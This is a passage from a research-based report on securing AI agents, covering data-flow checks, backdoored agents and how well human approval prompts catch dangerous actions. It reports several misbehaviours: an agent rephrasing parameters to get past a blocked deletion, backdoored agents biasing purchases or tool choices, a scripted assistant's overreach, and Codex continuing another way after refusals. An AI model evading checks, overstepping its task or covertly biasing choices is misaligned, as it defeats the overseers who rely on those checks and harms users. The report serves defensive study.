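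The other tests without AGATE suggest why the origin of data matters more than its appearance. Four candidate attacks that carried recognizable credentials failed on both harnesses because the agents stopped or cleaned up the data. Another, which carried a value resembling a checksum (a string used to verify a file), succeeded on both. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the disguise may not fully explain the different results.

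AGATE's main deployment tests used 12 business scenarios, including refunds, messages and mailbox cleaning. When the operator had broadly declared all 22 tools, the data check made 23 of AGATE's 28 refusals. When the operator had declared none, the authorization check made 11 of 19. One scenario can produce several refused calls, so these counts don't measure how many attacks AGATE prevented.

In earlier rounds, agents made the call the researchers were watching for in all 12 scenarios on a harness where AGATE could only observe, and in two of 12 on a harness where it could block. The comparison is unreliable because the harnesses were different products, and an instruction carrying the scenario's content reached only the harness where AGATE could only observe. One of the two calls on the blocking harness was a legitimate message to the right person.

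The other was a real failure, in a task to clean a mailbox. Permanent deletion required an approval, which the attacker had forged in a memory file. AGATE refused a call because of the data it contained. The agent then rewrote the parameters, the text no longer matched, and its request for permanent deletion went through. The tool was a simulation, so no mail was lost. This agent had no known backdoor and got around the rule by rephrasing, which language models do routinely.

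The data check also interfered with harmless work. In six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios, it blocked at least one call. Of the eight calls it blocked, five legitimately reused a file's contents, and two were blocked because the check confused files with similar names. In the last case, the check correctly applied the configured rule, but the transfer was part of a harmless task. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result. A company that loosens the rule to avoid such interruptions will also let more stolen data through.

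AGATE has a separate memory for repeated actions, which is relevant to the accounts agent's duplicate payment. It groups requests by target and requires a new approval when a request recurs. It could treat two genuine invoices from Northgate Paper as a repeat, whereas a list of paid invoice numbers would distinguish them.

Blocking one route can also shift attacks to another. In one deployment, the number of attack sequences that achieved their effect through a reading tool rose from three to eight after the researchers restricted command execution. They did not track the same attacks before and after, so the figures don't give the rate at which attacks shift. Still, the increase is a reason to repeat an analysis like the table above whenever permissions change.

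### What data-flow rules miss

Text matching fails when the agent changes the text. AGATE is designed to decode common encodings before comparing text, but the tested version did not, so the results give no evidence that it would have caught Back-Reveal's encoded data. Zhang and colleagues also list translation and inference among the gaps. For example, an agent that reads the payroll file and reports that "the finance director earns about twice what her deputy does" has disclosed private information without copying any text.

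Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways in which information escapes ordinary tracking:

- The agent rewrites the content. In their example, a confidential patient note reappears in a research memo in polished language, with no sentence intact.
- The content changes a decision without appearing in the resulting call. A poisoned search result might make the agent choose a different tool.
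- The agent stores the content in memory and uses it in a later session, after the tracker has discarded its labels.

Their system, NeuroTaint, searches the agent's logs for all three. It compares meanings as well as words, keeps labels with stored memories, and tests for hidden influence by checking whether the agent would still have made a call if a suspicious source had contained something neutral. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. FIDES, an earlier label-based system, scored 0.522. The scenarios included the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find, so the gap might be smaller on a benchmark by other researchers.

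NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has acted, so it could reveal a leak but not prevent one. Its test for hidden influence is also poorly suited to backdoors. If the date triggers the accounts agent to make a harmful payment, replacing an email's text with something neutral won't change the payment, so the test won't trace it to an outside source. NeuroTaint's search for copied or paraphrased content should still work, since that depends on what the tool call contains.

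Even perfect data-flow tracking wouldn't catch a wrong total, because the auditor is allowed to receive totals and a false one discloses nothing that the policy protects. Data-flow rules restrict where information may go and what may influence an action, but they don't ensure that a permitted message is true.

### Biased choices and corrupted results

Yang, Bi and colleagues demonstrated backdoors of this kind early in the study of agents, in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024). They trained versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model even then, and had some of them shop in a simulated online store. When a user asked for sneakers, one backdoored agent searched only for Adidas products. Another searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it bought them without checking whether another pair suited the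 user better.

In the strongest versions, the first agent showed the planted preference in all 100 of its tests and the second in 78%. No permission rule would have stopped either one, because searching for Adidas sneakers and buying them are ordinary uses of a shopping agent's tools.

The usual measure of success, task completion, also hid the damage. The first agent completed 94% of its sneaker purchases, compared with 84% for a model trained on the same number of clean examples, so a company that counted completed tasks would have thought the backdoored agent was better. But its score for how well the purchase matched the request was only 48.3, compared with 61.8 for the clean model.

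A single purchase doesn't reveal the bias either. In tests of the second backdoor, clean models also showed the favored behavior 7% to 9% of the time, because Adidas sneakers were among the results. To detect a preference, the company has to compare many purchases with what a fair process would have chosen. Yang and colleagues also tried a detector that looked for unusual activity inside the model. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean samples, it missed 83% to 100% of the backdoored ones.

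The paper's third backdoor taught an agent to prefer one of its three translation tools. The agent completed about as many translation tasks as a clean model. The user still gets a correct translation, but whoever operates the preferred tool can read the text. An allowlist can remove that tool if the company doesn't trust its operator, but the preference breaks no rule if the company has approved all three.

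These experiments used an old model and simple tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the distinction between harmful actions and harmful choices doesn't depend on the model. *AgentDojo* describes a similar limit on a defense that divides the work among isolated agents. In its example, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains an instruction to always select that hotel. Isolation would stop the instruction from taking over the rest of the task, but the recommendation could still be wrong.

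The accounts agent could favor one supplier, Northgate Paper, by paying its invoices the day they arrive and paying its competitors on the last permitted day. Each payment would be correct, so a person approving them one at a time would see nothing wrong. This is a reason to show reviewers the cumulative effects of the agent's actions.

The most reliable remedy is to take the choice away from the model. Ordinary code can sort approved invoices by due date, compute the totals from the payment service's records, and send them to the auditor. It can also compare each invoice with earlier ones and send a warning that the model cannot suppress. This works for the accounts agent because code can calculate the right answers. It would not work for an agent that recommends hotels or summarizes contracts, because the model is used there for its judgment.

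Reading invoices is hard to hand over because they arrive in many layouts, so even the accounts agent would keep that one task. If a triggered agent reports 1,900 from a Northgate invoice for 1,800, the supplier, the account and the amount all pass their checks. The company will catch the error only if it has the correct amount from another source, such as its purchase order.

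## What did research on earlier permission prompts find?

An approval prompt can stop some harmful actions that the rules permit, because the person answering may know that nobody owes Northgate Paper 4,900. But the prompt works only if that person reads the request, understands it and is willing to hold up the work. Researchers studied these conditions on phones, in web browsers and in consent dialogs long before companies used AI agents. The requests have changed since then, but the results are still useful because they are about how people respond to requests.

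### Android's permission screen

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that Android phones displayed before installing an app. The screen listed what the app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages. Android had 134 such permissions, and users had to accept everything an app requested or cancel the installation.

The researchers ran two studies so they could check the results of each against the other. One was a survey of 308 Android users, which had the larger sample but relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit. In the other, the researchers watched 25 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. They asked these participants to find a coupon app and didn't tell them the study was about security.

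Both studies found that about 17% of people paid attention to the permissions. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at them the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, the researchers could assess the attention of 24 participants. Four looked at the permission list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

Few people understood the permissions either. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Slightly more than half of the answers included at least one correct option.

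Many people seemed to rely on the large category headings instead of the smaller text below them. For example, the permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% knew that it let the app place calls.

The coffee-shop participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, and on average they got 39% right. Only nine of the 25 correctly answered whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which was no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some Android programming experience, but he didn't know whether text messages had their own permission, so he assumed that others on the list covered them. To work out what an app can't do, a user has to know which permissions are missing from the list.

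In the survey, 57% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions, but respondents had just taken a quiz on permissions, which may have encouraged that answer. Five of the 25 coffee-shop participants could describe a real case. One of those five couldn't correctly explain any of the permissions on their own app, and another could explain only two of seven, so a refusal is weak evidence that someone understood the request. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever cancelled an installation because of them.

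### Browser warnings in everyday use

People responded much better to some browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed to users who had agreed to share usage data. The data came from normal browsing rather than a laboratory task.

The study covered three kinds of full-page warning. A malware warning means the site may infect the computer, and a phishing warning means the site may trick the user into revealing a password. A certificate warning means the browser can't verify the site's identity. The user could leave or "click through" to the site after any of these warnings.

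| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, people ignored warnings much more often, partly because browser warnings were worse then and partly because people behave differently in a laboratory. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which 80% of Firefox users clicked through a certificate warning on their bank's website. More than 40% of the participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those who used their own bank passwords did. Studies that ask people to approve an agent's actions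 in a made-up task may therefore make them look more careless than they would be with their own money.

The design of warnings also made a difference in the earlier experiments. Egelman and colleagues sent phishing emails to 60 people who thought they were in a study about shopping. The emails fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which didn't interrupt what they were doing. Among those who saw a warning that did interrupt them, the emails fooled 45% with Internet Explorer's version and nobody with Firefox's.

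The gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings is harder to interpret, because Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. If someone left one suspicious site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine from ten (90%) for the same choices.

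Chrome also blocked access entirely when it couldn't verify certain important sites, including Google and PayPal. Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that users could bypass, so Chrome's figure excludes these cases. They calculate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox's warning also looked different from Chrome's, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, but they couldn't isolate the effect of appearance.

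Requiring more clicks did not seem to deter people. Bypassing Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of those who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. The researchers suggest that people decide once and then click through whatever steps remain. If so, asking "Are you sure?" after an approval prompt would add little protection.

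People also rarely asked for more information. They clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so the prompt itself has to include anything a person needs to decide.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. Someone who has dismissed the same dialog many times with no bad result may start dismissing it before reading it. Security researchers often call this warning fatigue. Approval fatigue is the equivalent for requests from an agent.

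In their coffee shop study, Felt and colleagues saw signs that people stop paying attention to permission warnings they see often. Of the ten participants who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them, three said they used to. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many of them did. At the time, about 90% of apps displayed a permission warning, so the warning did little to distinguish a risky app from a safe one.

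Chrome's certificate warnings followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They appeared mainly because the browser didn't trust the certificate's issuer, the certificate was for a different site name, or it had expired.

| Cause | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time within which about half the clicks came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
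| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People clicked through warnings more often and faster when the type of error was more common. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of fatigue, but a comparison of only three types of error can't establish the cause. An expired certificate might be more surprising because it often appears on a site that worked the day before.

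A habit learned from one dialog can also affect how people respond to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. The researchers attribute this to the many license agreements people must accept before using a program. They used response times and help page visits to tell considered answers from automatic ones. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent.

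Someone could therefore approve out of habit even the first agent request they see, if it looks like the dialogs they already dismiss. These results also support making prompts for dangerous actions look different from routine ones. The benefit would probably fade if the agent's harmless requests used the new design just as often. A new design also can't help someone who reads the prompt but doesn't understand it.

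Layout can encourage automatic answers too. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) found that participants who saw a cookie dialog with a default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group. They also recalled their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. An approval prompt with "Allow" already highlighted might have a similar effect.

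Some prompts appear often because security isn't their main purpose. In Windows, User Account Control displays a prompt when a program needs administrator rights. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that these prompts exist mainly for convenience, though many people believed they could stop malicious software from getting those rights. Without the prompts, people would have to switch to an administrator account for some operations, and most would switch once and never switch back. A company that relies on the prompts in an agent product should find out whether the vendor intends them as a security control.

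### Three causes of a bad approval

A person who approves a harmful request may not have looked at it, may not have understood it, or may have understood it and decided the risk was worth taking. The log records the same approval in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

When people don't look at prompts, the main remedy is to show fewer of them. Felt and colleagues recommend hiding permissions with no clear risk, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device, because people who see pointless warnings learn that all warnings are unimportant. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate, before introducing a new warning, how often it will appear. Remembering earlier decisions also helps, provided that the remembered approval doesn't cover too much. A longer explanation won't help someone who dismisses the prompt in a second and a half, and it may make the next person less willing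 to read.

When people don't understand a permission prompt, its content has to change. Felt and colleagues found that people often couldn't connect a technical permission with anything bad that might happen to them. They suggest describing the risk instead of the resource, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access".

Comparing the two browsers gives some evidence that people use information when they see it early enough. Chrome's main warning described the specific certificate problem, and click-through rates varied by 24 percentage points between problems. Firefox described the problem in the dialog just before the final click, when most people had probably already made up their minds. People who saw that dialog confirmed between 80% and 88% of the time for every common problem.

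Giving people finer choices doesn't necessarily help. Felt and colleagues advised against letting users accept or refuse each Android permission separately until users understood the permissions better. This is a reason for the accounts agent's harness to handle detailed distinctions with rules where possible and leave the person a few decisions they can understand.

People can reasonably decide that a risk is worth taking, and better wording may not change that decision. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research which found that 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used certificates triggered a false warning because of setup errors. A person who had safely visited such a site many times had a good reason to continue past the warning.

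Technical skill doesn't reliably make people more cautious either. Linux users, whom the researchers assume to be more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so overconfidence might explain part of the difference. However, Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's malware warnings.

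If people have good reason to think a warning is false, the remedy is to produce fewer false warnings. If they are taking a risk the company can't accept, the company has to remove the option to proceed, as Chrome did for some important sites. The accounts agent's harness should refuse a payment to an unknown account outright, since an employee with a deadline might approve it. The company could also give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for getting the invoices paid on time.

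A company can use some of these researchers' methods to find out which cause is responsible. It can check response times for approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the request. Felt and colleagues had participants describe the page they had just passed, which distinguished those who had seen the permissions from those who had only clicked. Asking employees why they approved a request would help identify those who understood the risk and accepted it.

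### How far the findings apply to agents

Agents can produce many more prompts than browsers did. In about five weeks, Chrome displayed 16.7 million certificate warnings on 4.5 million computers and phones, an average of fewer than four per device. The warnings seemed to cause fatigue even at that rate, and an agent can make that many requests in a single task. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. In their review of earlier permission research, they also note that people often grant too much when they face too many prompts.

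Harmful requests may also be much rarer among an agent's prompts than among browser warnings. Nearly every malware and phishing warning in the browser study was correct, so a user who always left the site was almost always right. Suppose the accounts agent requests 20 approvals a day for 250 working days, and its backdoor causes one harmful request that year. Someone who approved all 5,000 requests without reading them would be right 99.98% of the time, and could conclude from experience that reading the prompts was a waste of effort.

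The low click-through rates for malware warnings are a poor guide to how people will treat an agent's requests. Chrome's certificate warnings are a closer comparison because they were often false alarms. But those warnings advised people to leave, whereas an approval prompt may present a choice without any sign that something is wrong.

Agent prompts can also be harder to understand. Android described its permissions in a few words of ordinary English, and most people still misunderstood them. A coding agent may request approval for a long shell command. Its users probably know more about computers than the average phone owner, but even a command they understand can run code they haven't seen, as with the test files described earlier.

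A person can also understand an agent's request and still lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like the earlier one in which the accounts agent sends raw invoice rows to the auditor, except that the agent first copies the rows into a file called `report.csv`. A person who sees only the final request can't tell what the file contains. Clearer wording about the email would not fix this, because the person needs to know about the earlier step. In the paper's experiment with 80 people, participants approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt included the task's history and the user's original instructions.

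Delegation can make this worse. Browser users know why they opened a website, but people usually give an agent a job to avoid following every step, so they may have to reconstruct what it has been doing when a request arrives. Refusing could also leave them to finish the job themselves. But they may care less about one particular step than a browser user cares about reaching a chosen site. If the agent can finish the invoices another way, they lose little by refusing a strange command. None of these older studies measured which effect is stronger.

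Changing when a permission prompt appears probably won't be enough on its own to make people pay attention to it. Android's designers put permissions on the installation screen because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to click "OK" on everything. Most people ignored the installation screen too, and it appeared before they could see which feature needed which permission. An agent's prompts appear while it is working, so they can be more specific, but many earlier studies found that people dismiss security dialogs that interrupt a task.

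Felt and colleagues suggest looking for designs that avoid dialogs entirely, such as ones that build permission into something the user already does. If the harness requires each payment to match an invoice that an employee has approved, that approval could replace a payment prompt. This would not work for steps nobody could anticipate, such as a command the agent needs to fix an unexpected error.

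In the browser studies, the browser maker wrote the warnings, so a suspicious site couldn't influence the wording, but a backdoored agent may be able to influence its own approval prompts. Felt and colleagues suggested giving Android developers space to explain why their apps needed each permission. If an approval prompt includes a similar explanation from the model, a triggered backdoor can use it to make a harmful request sound routine. The description of the action therefore has to come from the harness, which has the actual tool call.

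One Android finding may offer more hope against backdoors than against other mistakes by agents. Six of the 25 coffee-shop participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, and Felt and colleagues thought a few careful users could protect many others by publishing what they noticed. Many companies may run the same downloaded model, and a date trigger would activate the backdoor at all of them at about the same time. One employee who noticed an unexplained upload could warn the other companies. The warning would come too late for companies whose agents had already sent their passwords, and it wouldn't help against a trigger that appears at only one company.

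## Do people stop a dangerous agent action when asked to approve it?

An employee can give that warning only after noticing the upload among the agent's other requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous request, and gives figures on how users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, answer approval prompts in their own work.

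### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew the study was evaluating them, but not that it was measuring their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

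Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Those who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Habituation would produce a decline like this, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who clicked fastest may have gone through the most prompts before seeing it.

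Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. People sometimes refuse a harmless command because they would rather do something else, which may explain a few of the 143 refusals. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, a 5% refusal rate late in a session would mean they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

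The testers had nothing of their own at stake, since the files in the test environment weren't theirs. People in laboratory studies of browser warnings took more risks for the same reason, so developers might do better on their own computers. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. A developer at work may also have answered thousands of prompts over several months, far more than anyone could in one session.

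It isn't clear how well the testers understood commands. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers in the text and as paid developers in the caption on its chart. It gives no example of a dangerous command, so readers can't judge how easy the commands were to recognize.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans would use the automated reviewer by default instead of asking the user. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation requests won't lead to safe behavior. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

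People also let harmful actions through when their own work is at risk. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This figure leaves out harmful actions that users refused to approve, so it can't be converted into a catch rate.

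### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because it depends mostly on how people treat harmless requests:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *b* + *h* × *u*

Here *h* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *b* is the share of harmless requests that people approve, and *u* is the share of dangerous requests that they approve.

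Suppose a company's developers answer 10,000 approval requests, ten of which are dangerous, so *h* is 0.1%. Careful developers might approve 9,700 of the harmless requests and none of the dangerous ones, for an approval rate of 97.0%, while careless developers might approve the same 9,700 and nine of the dangerous ones, for a rate of 97.1%. The rates are almost identical, although the careful developers stop every attack and the careless ones stop only one in ten. To tell the two groups apart, the company would have to look at the dangerous requests separately, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

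Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, which Claude sometimes presents for approval before it starts work. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans, so they don't accept everything Claude shows them. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which is seldom a reason to reject a command that runs the tests. The higher approval rate for prompts could reflect both less attention and fewer reasons to refuse.

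Users' settings are better evidence of how little review takes place, because they can remove the approval decision. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python, but the report's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. A rule that permits Python permits nearly anything, as explained earlier, so a payload could run under either kind of rule without an approval request.

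The 97% covers only the prompts that people still received. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. Some of those users may have first isolated the agent from anything valuable, which would make the choice more reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did.

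### When people write the rules first

Writing rules in advance might help people avoid hasty approvals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each of them supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel plans and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of the task. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

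Some participants approved or denied each action individually. Others reviewed only the ten actions a model had set aside for them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
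|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group whose prompts a model selected, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned all of the last recruits to the rule-writing group to fill it. Excluding them widened the gap with per-action approval to 25.0 points.

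The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 led to a prompt, where participants approved 133.

That is an approval rate of 66.8%, compared with 40.3% among the people who had to decide every action. Part of the gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people more willing to agree. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even with the automatic decisions included, 60.4% of the overreach in the rule-writing group went ahead. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that the system is already protecting them. Yan didn't test that explanation,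 but participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked the least.

Both of the assistant's attempts to read private data were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without interfering with the task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they didn't know which requests were coming. But some participants then approved actions they had earlier opposed. Before the task, they had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve the matching overreach, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

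A rule that sends every unusual payment to an employee stops a harmful one only if the employee rejects it, so the accounts agent's harness should still automatically block any action the company never wants.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

People asked to approve each action in Yan's study stopped 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. In Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts, the twenty participants who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action refused 45.0% of the unsafe requests.

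| | Anthropic | Yan, every action approved by hand | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people without software backgrounds | 20 volunteers |
| Their role | Take part in a coding study | Supervise an assistant | Review an agent's requests |
| What they saw | A command | A sentence in everyday language | A short description |
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
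| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not reported | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The last row shows that participants in the two smaller studies could often tell a bad request from a harmless one, and weren't just refusing more of everything.

The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the difference. Yan's participants read plain sentences such as "Read your recent bank transactions", while Anthropic's testers had to recognize danger in a command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products display a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than any other common design.

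The proportion of bad requests probably matters too. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, and they warn that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what a real user would experience.

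The participants also had different tasks. Yan told people to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", so their only task was to judge the requests. A person in a coding study has code to finish, and each approval prompt interrupts that work.

Many of Anthropic's testers answered more prompts than Yan's participants, who answered at most 18, but longer sessions don't fully explain why the testers missed the dangerous command. Even testers who saw it early caught it only about 17% of the time. In Yan's study, people who received ten prompts blocked slightly less overreach than people who received 18, though even 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

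Based on severity alone, Anthropic's testers should have been more likely than Yan's participants to block what they were shown, because the testers' command was clearly dangerous and much of the overreach in Yan's study was mild. Participants could reasonably have wanted some of it. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had requested the call. The 34 participants blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions.

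None of the three studies varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide for a coding agent that displays commands all day. An accounts agent that makes a few payment requests in plain language might get closer attention, as in the smaller studies. But if a backdoor stays inactive for a year, harmful requests would be far rarer than in any of the three studies.

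### Approvals at work

Reports of real accidents show how approval fails outside an experiment. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems. The reports covered 13 products and comprised 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had a coding agent label the whole set and reviewed its work.

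Gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, an automatic setting approved the action, so nobody looked at it. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

Approval prompts can be hard to read even when the task is simple. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could also choose never to be asked again about `sed -i`, which would have given Codex lasting permission to edit files in place with that command. Even a short command such as `python3 setup.py` can run code the user hasn't seen.

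These incident reports can't show how often people stop a dangerous action, because someone who refuses a bad command has no accident to report. Users also can't report harm they never notice. In cases where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The cases in the last group typically involved stolen passwords or keys, and security researchers had reported them. SilentCall's payload was this kind of theft, which incident reports probably undercount.

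Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

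In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it could help a payload that steals data get approval. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve an action that only reads data. Reading a password file changes nothing on the computer, but the agent can then do harm by sending the contents out.

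Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The most developers said this about access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), and the fewest about reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%). An approval prompt for an upload like SilentCall's would therefore get more attention if it showed the name of the credentials file than if it only mentioned a network connection.

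Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code is no substitute for checking actions before approving them, because an upload of credentials leaves no trace in the finished program. Habit can also weaken code review. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents approved 27.9% of it early on and 42.4% later.

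Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had used them, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

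Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a random sample. Respondents may overestimate how carefully they read prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, though many of them might also have said that they read prompts carefully.

An agent may keep working toward the same goal after a person refuses a request. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he denied several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent then stopped requesting approval and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. If the model is suspect, the person needs a way to end the whole run, as one of Progent's fallbacks does.

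### A payload beside a legitimate call

None of these studies tested SilentCall's scenario, in which a backdoored model makes the tool call the user wanted and adds a harmful one. Anthropic changed the text of a prompt, and Yan used a scripted assistant. The incident reports attribute the incidents to model mistakes, ignored instructions and prompt injection, not to tampered weights.

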